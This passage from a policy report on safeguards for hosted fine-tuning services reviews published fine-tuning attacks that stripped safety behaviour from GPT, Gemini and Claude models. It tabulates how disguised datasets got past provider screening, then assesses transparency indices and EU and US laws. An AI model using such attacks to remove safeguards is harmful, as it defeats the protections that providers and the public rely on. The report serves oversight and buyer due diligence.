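The study also supports the evidence from AWS's error messages that Bedrock screens some jobs. Bedrock flagged a collection of book extracts that the researchers had treated as harmless. This may have been a false rejection, though fiction can contain violent or sexual passages.

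The Gemini results suggest that a screen can be useful even if attackers get past it. Because Vertex AI accepted openly harmful data, the researchers could compare that data with the weaker mixture they used on screened services. The openly harmful data raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's harm score by about 50 percentage points more than the weaker mixture did. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was more vulnerable to the weaker mixture, the difference was only 10 to 20 points.

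### Work from 2026

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that preference tuning on data that looks harmless can also make a model comply with more harmful requests. It warns that commercial services may have safeguards it didn't study, such as human review, and describes its results as evidence of one way that safety can fail.

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a public moderation model, which flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful examples but only 7 of 100 altered ones. This resembles what happened with OpenAI's screen in 2024, but the paper tested a classifier, not a provider. If a provider says it screens data with a similar classifier, a buyer could ask how well the classifier detects altered examples.

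The table below summarises the seven studies that attacked a commercial service. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared from row to row.

| Study | Provider and model | Training examples | Cost | Job accepted? | Change in answers | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 to 100 | Under $0.20 for ten | Yes | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to as much as 91.8% | Told before publication; possible changes |
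| Zhan and colleagues, November 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 in total | Yes | Harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9% | Added filters; later blocked the dataset |
| Pelrine and colleagues, December 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 10 to 11,000 | No figure found | Harmless sets yes; openly harmful sets only for GPT-3.5 | Harmful answers from GPT-4 rose from 0.8% to as much as 80.8% | None found |
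| Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | More than 20,000 | About $5,300, estimated above | Openly harmful set no; disguised set yes | Harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 99.4% | Had over 90 days' notice; no specific fix found |
| Bowen and colleagues, August 2024 | OpenAI, four models | 5,000 | About a day of one author's time for the GPT-4o attack | Some models disabled; altered set passed for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's refusals fell from 94% to 4% | None found |
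| Davies and colleagues, February 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1,035 | No figure found | Yes | GPT-4o answered 98.4% of prohibited explosives questions correctly after tuning | None found |
| Murphy and colleagues, July 2025 | OpenAI, Google and AWS, nine models | 100 harmful, plus others | About $50 a job | Yes, at all three | Harm scores reached 0.8 or more out of 1 | None found |

### Who has and hasn't been tested

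In early 2024, Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to do so. The seven studies cover only some of these companies, and none tested a provider that hosts open-weight models.

| Provider | Models tested | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 7 |
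| Google, Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 |
| AWS, Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | 1 |
| Microsoft, Azure | None | 0 |
| Together AI | None | 0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Tinker | None | 0 |

Published attacks leave an important gap in the evidence about Microsoft, which will keep fine-tuning OpenAI models after OpenAI stops. The attacks on GPT-4o at OpenAI don't show what would happen on Azure, where Microsoft runs its own checks.

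Several of the studies also tuned open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen. But the researchers ran the training themselves, so no host had a chance to refuse the data. A general search for work from 2026 found no audit across providers. The search wasn't specifically for tests of open-weight hosts, so such a test may exist.

A paper whose researchers only used a host to train a harmful model is weaker evidence than a deliberate test of the host's safeguards. It shows that the host let one job run, but the researchers might have had permission or left out earlier rejections. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, gives Tinker credits to safety researchers and might treat their jobs differently from a stranger's.

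### Why the attacks can't rank providers

The number of published failures for each provider mostly reflects whom researchers chose to test. Ranking providers by fewest failures would put OpenAI last and Together AI near the top. However, OpenAI's models were famous, and OpenAI gave some researchers early access and free credits. A company that refused to cooperate might have fewer published failures.

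Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works. Suppose a screen stops 95% of harmful datasets and a team tries 20 different versions. If the chances are independent, at least one version gets through about 64% of the time:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The team could then truthfully report that it had beaten the screen. That report is a useful warning, since a real attacker can also try 20 times, but it doesn't show the 95% catch rate. Some of these papers are more informative because they also report rejected datasets, though usually as a step towards an attack that worked.

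A provider that doesn't screen training data is even less likely to be the subject of a paper, because researchers have no screen to defeat. Murphy and colleagues designed their main datasets to get past the checks at OpenAI and AWS, and they mention only briefly that Google's Vertex AI lacks data moderation. If they had studied only Google, they might not have thought its acceptance of a harmful file was enough for a paper.

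Differences in measurement add to the problem. For GPT-3.5 before any fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues reported a harmful-answer rate of 1.8%, and Pelrine and colleagues reported 63.7%. The second team's prompts encouraged harmful answers, so the gap is weak evidence about the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also reports that automated safety ratings become unreliable when fine-tuning makes a model's answers incoherent.

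Even the study of three providers wasn't a controlled comparison. The researchers used different harmless data for Claude than for most other models, and their own tests showed that this choice could change the scores. A fair comparison would require submitting the same material to every provider at about the same time.

The results also go out of date. OpenAI blocked one dataset within about a month, and it plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions in January 2027. A buyer choosing a service after that can't rely on results from those models, whether OpenAI's checks failed or succeeded.

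A published attack shows that a particular check failed on a particular date. That disproves any claim that the check stops all harmful fine-tuning, and it can go in the grid as a dated note beside the relevant cell. For example, a note on OpenAI's data screening could record that in 2024 the screening rejected an openly harmful dataset for GPT-4 but accepted a disguised one.

A buyer can then ask the provider whether it has repeated the attack since, and what share of attempts its checks now stop. Murphy and colleagues released datasets and scoring tools that providers can use for these tests. Buyers should ask the same questions of a provider that never appears in the literature.

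## What transparency indices and safety scorecards ask about fine-tuning

Stanford researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Only the AI Safety Index has an item on fine-tuning. Neither index currently covers Microsoft, Together AI or Thinking Machines Lab.

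### Stanford's transparency index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Stanford's index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each one on which it discloses enough.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Items on enforcing usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Enforcement, reasons given to users, appeals |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The same |
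| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Methods of enforcement, enforcement statistics |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) relied on information that companies had already published. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), companies submitted reports, which could include previously unpublished information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used reports from seven companies, and its team compiled reports for the other six. Two team members scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. In July 2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's home page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

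Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators for 2025 and kept nine unchanged, so the averages aren't directly comparable. None of the 100 definitions mentions fine-tuning by customers. Fine-tuning does appear as something developers do themselves. For example, a sample answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* describes a developer's model as a fine-tuned version of another.

Three of the 2025 indicators come closest to covering the safeguards a fine-tuning customer would care about. One covers the protections against adversarial attacks that a developer offers or recommends to companies building on its model. Another covers how the developer enforces its acceptable-use policy, and the third covers whether it publishes enforcement statistics.

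Even full marks on these items reveal little about fine-tuning. Google got every point for downstream safeguards, yet its tuning guides describe no screening of training data and no required safety test. Anthropic got every point for its usage policy, including the point for statistics, but its figures on banned accounts don't include fine-tuning jobs.

### Usage-policy enforcement since 2023

The 2023 edition included a study of ten developers' usage policies. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, all ten disclosed what users could and couldn't do, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules. Only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

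In 2024, several companies explained for the first time how they enforce their usage policies. Wan and colleagues don't give a comparable count for 2025 in their main results, but their scores imply that at least six of the 13 companies got a point for enforcement. All 13 got the two usage-policy points for disclosing who may use their models and for what. The other three points are for enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences in policy. Anthropic got all three, and five other companies got two, at least one of which must be for enforcement. Another six got one point, which could have been for regional differences, and Meta got none.

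That suggests some improvement over three in ten, although the companies and rules had changed. But OpenAI disclosed less about enforcement than before. In 2024, it described automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans, while Wan and colleagues found much less in its 2025 documentation for o3, one of its reasoning models.

The 2025 edition also dropped the items on reasons and appeals. Those items would have helped customers like Cohen, whose fine-tuning job Azure rejected without identifying the lines responsible. Statistics on how often a provider acts don't help a rejected customer fix a training file.

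### Scoring Google and Together AI on one indicator

The indicator on enforcement methods is defined in one line: "What are the methods used by the developer to enforce the acceptable use policy?" By that definition, Google would earn a point for the documents already described and Together AI would not. These scores are illustrative and are not Stanford's.

Google explains how it detects and handles violations, whereas Together only reserves the right to monitor customers and suspend accounts.

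The scores reflect a real difference in disclosure. However, Google would earn its point only for monitoring models in use, so a buyer shouldn't take the point as evidence that Google checks fine-tuning jobs.

### The AI Safety Index and its fine-tuning item

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", covers whether companies prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's safety measures. The institute has added only two indicators since its *AI Safety Index* (2025), on safety incidents and military use, so the fine-tuning indicator isn't new.

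The institute gave its reviewers a short summary of evidence on each company. The table below condenses those summaries and adds each company's overall grade and its grade for the area that contains the fine-tuning item. "Frontier" means a company's most capable models.

| Company | Evidence on fine-tuning and weights | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier weights protected; Claude 3 Haiku tunable on Bedrock with safety mitigations | B- | C+ |
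| OpenAI | Frontier weights protected; some models tunable, but the service is closing | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier weights protected; several Gemini models tunable with safety mitigations | C | C |
| Meta | Frontier weights protected; Llama weights released | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Frontier weights released | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Frontier weights protected; other Qwen weights released | C- | D- |
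| xAI | Frontier weights protected; Grok 1 weights released | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Frontier weights released | D- | F |
| Mistral | Frontier weights released | F | F |

Reviewers gave each company a single grade for current harms, which covers fine-tuning and eight other indicators, including benchmark results, watermarking and privacy. They could weight these however they liked. Z.ai got a better grade than Meta even though Z.ai releases its frontier weights and Meta protects its own, so other indicators probably mattered more. None of the institute's main recommendations to the companies concerns fine-tuning.

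The item also assumes that hosted fine-tuning keeps safety filters active, which a buyer needs to check. The institute defines hosted fine-tuning as taking place on a company's platform "where core safety filters remain active" and contrasts it with releasing weights that anyone can modify. But a host may have no such filters, or may let customers turn them off. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning its frontier models, the institute treats the service as not publicly available. That is sensible for a company that doesn't offer fine-tuning, but it could miss a service open only to selected customers.

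The summary for OpenAI omits both the data screening and the 13-category test. The summary for Google says that "Safety mitigations are in place" and cites Google's guide to supervised tuning, which describes no safety check on fine-tuning jobs. Google's fixed filters make that statement defensible, but a reviewer who read only these summaries could easily conclude that Google's fine-tuning safeguards were better documented than OpenAI's.

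The institute describes its current harms area as covering demonstrated outcomes, including how well safeguards withstand attacks. But its evidence on fine-tuning is mainly links to company documents and downloadable models. It cites none of the published attacks on OpenAI, Google or AWS, which would have been more relevant to that question.

The institute supplements public information with a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. None of the survey's four sections is devoted to fine-tuning, so adding a few questions about it would be an easy improvement.

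### Companies that neither index scores

Both organisations select companies based on the models those companies develop. The institute considers rankings on the public leaderboard Arena, continued investment in advanced models, and regional balance. Stanford selects prominent developers and scores each on one flagship model.

| Provider | Stanford, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
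|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scored on o3 | Graded |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | Not included |
| Google | Scored on Gemini 2.5 | Graded as Google DeepMind |
| AWS | Amazon scored on Nova Premier | Not included |
| Together AI | Not included | Not included |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not included | Not included |

Microsoft describes more controls than any other provider in the disclosure grid, but neither index now covers it because it declined to submit a report in 2025, after submitting one in 2024.

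Even when an index includes a company, it may score a different model from the one a customer wants to fine-tune. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 as OpenAI's model, but OpenAI's guides don't list o3 among the models available for fine-tuning. Amazon's score is for Nova, so it doesn't cover the tests that AWS describes for Claude.

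A host can appear in this kind of research if it also develops models. Hugging Face was included as a developer in the 2023 and 2024 editions of Stanford's transparency index. Together AI was one of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, which listed the company's own model, StripedHyena Nous. Thinking Machines Lab could qualify for a future edition of Stanford's index because of its model Inkling, but under the current method the score would cover Inkling, not every model that customers tune on Tinker.

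Percy Liang, who co-wrote the transparency index, also co-founded Together AI, a connection the team discloses. The index focuses on developers, so it leaves out Together along with other hosts such as Fireworks AI and Baseten, and there is no need to suspect favouritism. But if Stanford starts scoring hosts, someone without that connection should score Together.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although one company that declined to take part in 2025 said roughly that an index isn't suited to such companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers may demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. If so, hosts have a commercial reason to take part.

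### Three indicators for any provider

The draft indicators below follow Stanford's format but apply to any company that runs fine-tuning jobs, whether or not it developed the model. The sample answers are invented.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data screening | The provider states which jobs it screens, what harmful content it looks for and what happens when a job fails. | "We screen supervised and preference files for violence, fraud and sexual content. A job that fails doesn't start. We don't inspect graders." |
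| Post-training evaluation | The provider states which harms it tests for, which versions of the tuned model it tests and whether a failure blocks use and download. | "We test the final model and every saved checkpoint for eight kinds of harm. Customers can't use or download a version that fails." |
| Enforcement | The provider publishes yearly totals for jobs checked, jobs blocked, tuned models withdrawn and decisions reversed. | "We checked 40,000 jobs, blocked 310 and withdrew six models from service. We reversed 45 of these decisions." |

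A provider should get a separate score for each family of base models it offers. Otherwise Microsoft could earn a point for its checks on OpenAI models and appear to have made the same commitment for Llama.

A provider should also earn the point for data screening or post-training evaluation if it clearly states that it has no such check. Stanford similarly already lets a developer earn a point either for explaining how it grants free credits to outside researchers or for disclosing that it doesn't grant any.

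Microsoft would earn the data-screening point for the three models in its preview document, but OpenAI wouldn't, because its official passage on screening doesn't list prohibited content. OpenAI would also narrowly miss the evaluation point because it doesn't state whether it tests every checkpoint that customers can use, an omission it could fix with one sentence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wouldn't earn the third point for their enforcement figures because they don't report fine-tuning jobs separately.

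### Whether scoring disclosure rewards paperwork

Under these rules, a provider that admits it checks nothing could earn two points, while one with good but undocumented safeguards could earn none. Critics could reasonably object that such an index rewards disclosure rather than good safeguards.

Stanford's results partly support the objection. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports Stanford compiled. Scores also rose by nearly ten points on average after companies saw their initial results and responded. Some of that increase reflects useful new information, but it also shows that companies can raise their scores by putting effort into the index. IBM, which scored 95, formatted almost all its answers like Stanford's examples.

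It helps that Stanford's index no longer gives credit for vague statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". Specific questions can also lead companies to disclose new information. Earlier research found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they assessed described such measures, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures.

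The objection is therefore stronger against total scores than against individual items. One provider could get two points for describing its checks, and another could get two points for admitting it has none. Publishing their answers beside the points would show the difference. The admission would still help a buyer, who would know to arrange an independent test before using the model.

A false or exaggerated answer is harder to deal with. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't independently verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. An index could reduce this problem by giving a separate point to providers that let an outside tester submit harmful files and publish the share their screening stops. A provider with weak screening could still earn the point, but buyers would see the result.

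## Laws that require providers to disclose

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require large developers to disclose a lot about their own models, but almost nothing about the fine-tuning services they run for customers. These laws mostly don't cover companies that only host other developers' models.

A law helps someone comparing providers only if it applies to the company that runs the tuning service, covers its tuning safeguards and requires public disclosure. The EU's AI Act comes close to covering tuning safeguards for the most advanced models, but the details go to a regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) might require some public disclosure if a tuning service counts as hosting.

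### Who counts as a provider under the AI Act

For general-purpose models, the AI Act uses "provider" narrowly, to mean whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

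The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four main documents that these providers must produce.

| Document | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation on design, training and testing | The AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, on request |
| Information on capabilities, limits and acceptable use | Companies that build products on the model |
| Copyright policy | The FAQ mentions no duty to publish it |
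| Summary of the content used for training | The public |

None of these documents has to describe checks on customers' tuning jobs. The second is still worth requesting, because a company like the insurer in the earlier example may be entitled to it if the company builds a product on the model. It would cover the base model but not whether anyone screens training files.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can usually skip the first two documents, but they must still publish the training summary.

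A host generally doesn't have these duties because another company made the model. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uploads a model to another company's repository and remains the provider. Together AI is in a similar position to the repository's operator when it hosts Llama, although the example doesn't mention tuning. Thinking Machines Lab would be the provider of Inkling if it offers the model in the EU, but not of the Qwen models on Tinker.

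As an exception, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the duties pass to a company that builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU.

### One third of the original training compute

A customer or host that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the fine-tuning took more than a third as many computing operations as the original training.

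For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute C from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose a customer tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. The original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

Tuning: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

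One third of original training: 2.1 × 10²⁴

The tuning job would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the customer would need to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or 5 trillion. A 1 GB file, the largest Google accepts for supervised tuning, holds roughly 250 million tokens of English text, so training would have to go through it 20,000 times.

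The gap is somewhat larger for LoRA, because training doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights and so needs fewer operations per token than the formula gives.

Customers often can't find out how much compute the original training took, especially for closed models. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is still nearly 8,000 times the compute of the example job. But it is only 1/63 of the threshold for a customer who knows the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute, so a customer without that figure can come under the rules with a smaller fine-tuning job.

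Either way, the threshold has little to do with whether tuning removes a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by tuning it on ten examples. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes institutions that quickly changed what open-weight models could do by tuning them on fairly small datasets.

One could therefore argue that stripping the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if the job uses little compute. The guidelines leave some room for this argument because they call the one-third test "indicative" and require case-by-case assessment. But the FAQ states more firmly that a modifier becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when it passes the one-third mark. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

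The threshold makes more sense as a way to decide who has to write documentation. It is easy to calculate, and it means the insurer doesn't have to produce regulatory paperwork for a model that drafts claims letters. Even a customer who exceeded it would have to document only the modification and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the customer would also have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

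The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it may change its approach as the market develops. For now, a buyer can assume that ordinary hosted tuning doesn't create a new provider.

### Whether the host or the customer modifies the model

The one-third test applies only to someone other than the original provider, so it matters who counts as the modifier. In a hosted job, the customer chooses the data and the host runs the training. The Commission says in a footnote that the answer depends on the facts of each case, and that control over the model's weights may be an important factor, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API".

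That factor suggests that OpenAI is the modifier when a customer tunes GPT-4.1, because OpenAI keeps the weights. The one-third test would then not apply, since OpenAI is also the original provider. The Commission treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model's life, and duties for models with systemic risk last throughout that life. On this reading, if the base model had systemic risk, OpenAI would also have to consider the risks from customers' tuned versions, however small the tuning jobs.

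This is probably the best argument that the AI Act already requires closed-model vendors to have tuning safeguards, but it is an inference from a footnote. One could reasonably reply that the customer is the modifier, because the customer decides what the model will learn and what to use it for. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a separate AI Office FAQ in which responsibility depends on both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system. Operational control could also make the vendor responsible, because the vendor runs the tuned model on its own machines.

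Together AI holds the weights during training, but the customer can download them afterwards. The argument that the customer is the modifier is even stronger on Tinker, where the customer also writes the training loop. The Act's definition of a provider includes someone who has another company develop a model and releases it under their own name, which would fit a customer who commissions a fine-tuning job and sells the result.

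On Azure, Microsoft controls the weights of a model that OpenAI made. Under the footnote, Microsoft could be the modifier but not the original provider, and would then benefit from the one-third test. The same check on a base model might therefore be part of a legal duty for OpenAI but voluntary for Microsoft.

For open-weight hosts, the question currently has little practical effect. A 10-million-token job on Llama is far too small to make either the host or the customer a provider, whichever of them modifies the model.

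### Fine-tuning attacks in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

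Of the AI rules, this chapter comes closest to a duty on tuning safeguards. Companies that sign it agree to use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". They must also consider a model's vulnerability to the removal of its guardrails as a possible source of risk. Examples of suitable measures include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and limiting API access to vetted users, which resemble three of the five control points in the disclosure grid.

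However, signatories can choose other measures. A company that offered no tuning for its most advanced model could meet the standard without screening anything. The chapter also concentrates on four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A model tuned to write fraudulent invoices would probably not fall under any of these.

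Signatories must send the AI Office a report that describes all their safety measures, explains how these meet the standard and acknowledges the measures' limitations. This information would be very useful to a buyer, but the public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may also remove details from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

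Published attacks could still affect what companies tell the AI Office. A signatory has to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A result like the one Murphy and colleagues reported might be such grounds if it concerned a model with systemic risk. The AI Office would then receive the company's new assessment, but outsiders might see no change.

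The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expected these to intensify after that date, and would use its formal powers when they weren't enough. Outsiders may therefore learn little about early compliance problems.

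Enforcement will also come too late for most tuning of OpenAI's older models. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both qualify, but OpenAI will have shut them down by then.

### A new EU ban on intimate imagery

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act requires safeguards more directly, but only against one kind of harm. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendment prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that a company puts on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

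The ban covers images, video and audio, so it matters most for hosts that tune image models. The models of real people that 404 Media counted on Hugging Face are an example of the problem. How the ban applies to a tuned model may depend largely on whether the host or the customer puts the resulting system on the market, which is similar to the question of who modifies the model.

Mayer Brown's summary doesn't mention a duty to publish the safety measures. A buyer who needs image tuning could reasonably ask a host how it prepared for the December deadline.

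### Training files under the Digital Services Act

The DSA predates most commercial fine-tuning and was written mainly for web hosts, marketplaces and social media. It defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Its introductory text lists cloud computing as an example of hosting.

A tuning service stores customers' files, and Together AI keeps them even when a customer turns on zero data retention. But the service stores the files in order to train a model, so a lawyer could argue that the service as a whole isn't hosting. The argument for hosting is stronger for the training file, which the customer provided, than for the tuned model's answers, which the customer didn't write.

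If a tuning service does count as hosting, three of the DSA's duties become relevant:

- Article 14 requires the company's terms to explain its restrictions on customers' content and the tools it uses to enforce them, including automated decisions and human review.
- Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year on content moderation. For automated tools, the report must include indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate.
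- Article 17 requires a clear and specific statement of reasons when the company restricts a customer for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision and any use of automated tools.

Micro and small companies, which have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are generally exempt from the yearly reports. They still have to follow Articles 14 and 17.

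These duties would fill several gaps in the disclosure grid. If Together does check training files, Article 14 would require it to disclose more than that it "may monitor" use. Article 15 would require providers to publish error rates, which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft does for its tuning checks. Under Article 17, Cohen might have received a better explanation when Azure twice rejected his file for violence.

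Even so, Article 17 may not cover the last example. The restrictions it lists include removing content, closing an account and suspending all or part of a service. Refusing to start one training job could count as a partial suspension, but the fit isn't perfect. Rejecting a tuned model because of its answers fits less well, since the customer didn't provide those answers.

Article 8 of the DSA also rules out any general obligation for hosts to monitor what customers store. A company that screens carefully would therefore have to disclose more under Article 14 than one that screens nothing, because it would have methods to explain.

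Anthropic's DSA report leaves out fine-tuning, which suggests that companies may not interpret the DSA broadly of their own accord. A buyer in the EU could ask a host whether it considers its fine-tuning service hosting under the DSA and, if so, where it publishes the Article 14 information.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and that a "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

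The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixteenth of the threshold. A company that only fine-tunes models of that size for customers isn't a frontier developer.

The law is less clear for models already over the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes computing power used for the original training and any later fine-tuning. Read literally, that could mean that anyone who fine-tunes such a model, even on ten examples, has trained a frontier model. The legislature seems unlikely to have intended this, since an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and aimed at developers that use extraordinary amounts of computing power.

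California's SB-53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

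A developer that relies on its tuning safeguards to reduce catastrophic risk could describe them in that framework, so it is worth searching when filling in the grid for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But the law doesn't single out tuning, and its focus on catastrophic risk leaves out most of the harms in OpenAI's 13 categories.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered some models made by fine-tuning another covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An Assembly committee analysis gives the threshold for these models as 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about seven million times the size of the example job, so even this stricter bill would not have covered ordinary hosted tuning.

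In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation could then be needed.

### New York's RAISE Act and other American proposals

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revision as bringing the Act into line with California's law.

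The Act's duties fall on developers, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. A cloud company that only hosts a frontier model for customers in New York would not meet that definition, even though the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which seems broad enough to include a model on a host's servers.

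New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As in California, a published framework could mention fine-tuning, but the law firms' summaries don't list it as a required topic.

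Both state laws could face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a buyer should check for successful court challenges or new federal legislation before relying on either Act.

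In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed a rule that would have applied more directly to hosts. It would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. This would have strengthened customer vetting, but the reports would have gone to the government, and most tuning jobs would have been much too small to require one.

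The table below leaves out that proposal, along with Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, because their current status needs checking. "Developer only" means that a company has duties for sufficiently large models it trained, but not for other developers' models that it hosts.

| Law | Closed-model vendor | General cloud provider | Open-weight host or low-level training interface | What it requires about tuning safeguards | Who sees the details |
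|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties | Yes | Developer only | Developer only | Nothing specific | AI Office and business customers; the training summary is public |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes, for its most advanced models | Developer only | Developer only | Code signatories' measures must withstand fine-tuning attacks | AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
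| EU AI Act, ban on intimate imagery | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Reasonable measures against one kind of harm | No duty to publish found |
| EU Digital Services Act | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, with no yearly report from small companies | A description of any screening, but no duty to screen | The public; affected customers get reasons |
| California SB 53 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Developer only | Developer only | Nothing specific | Framework and model reports are public; risk assessments and incident reports go to the state |
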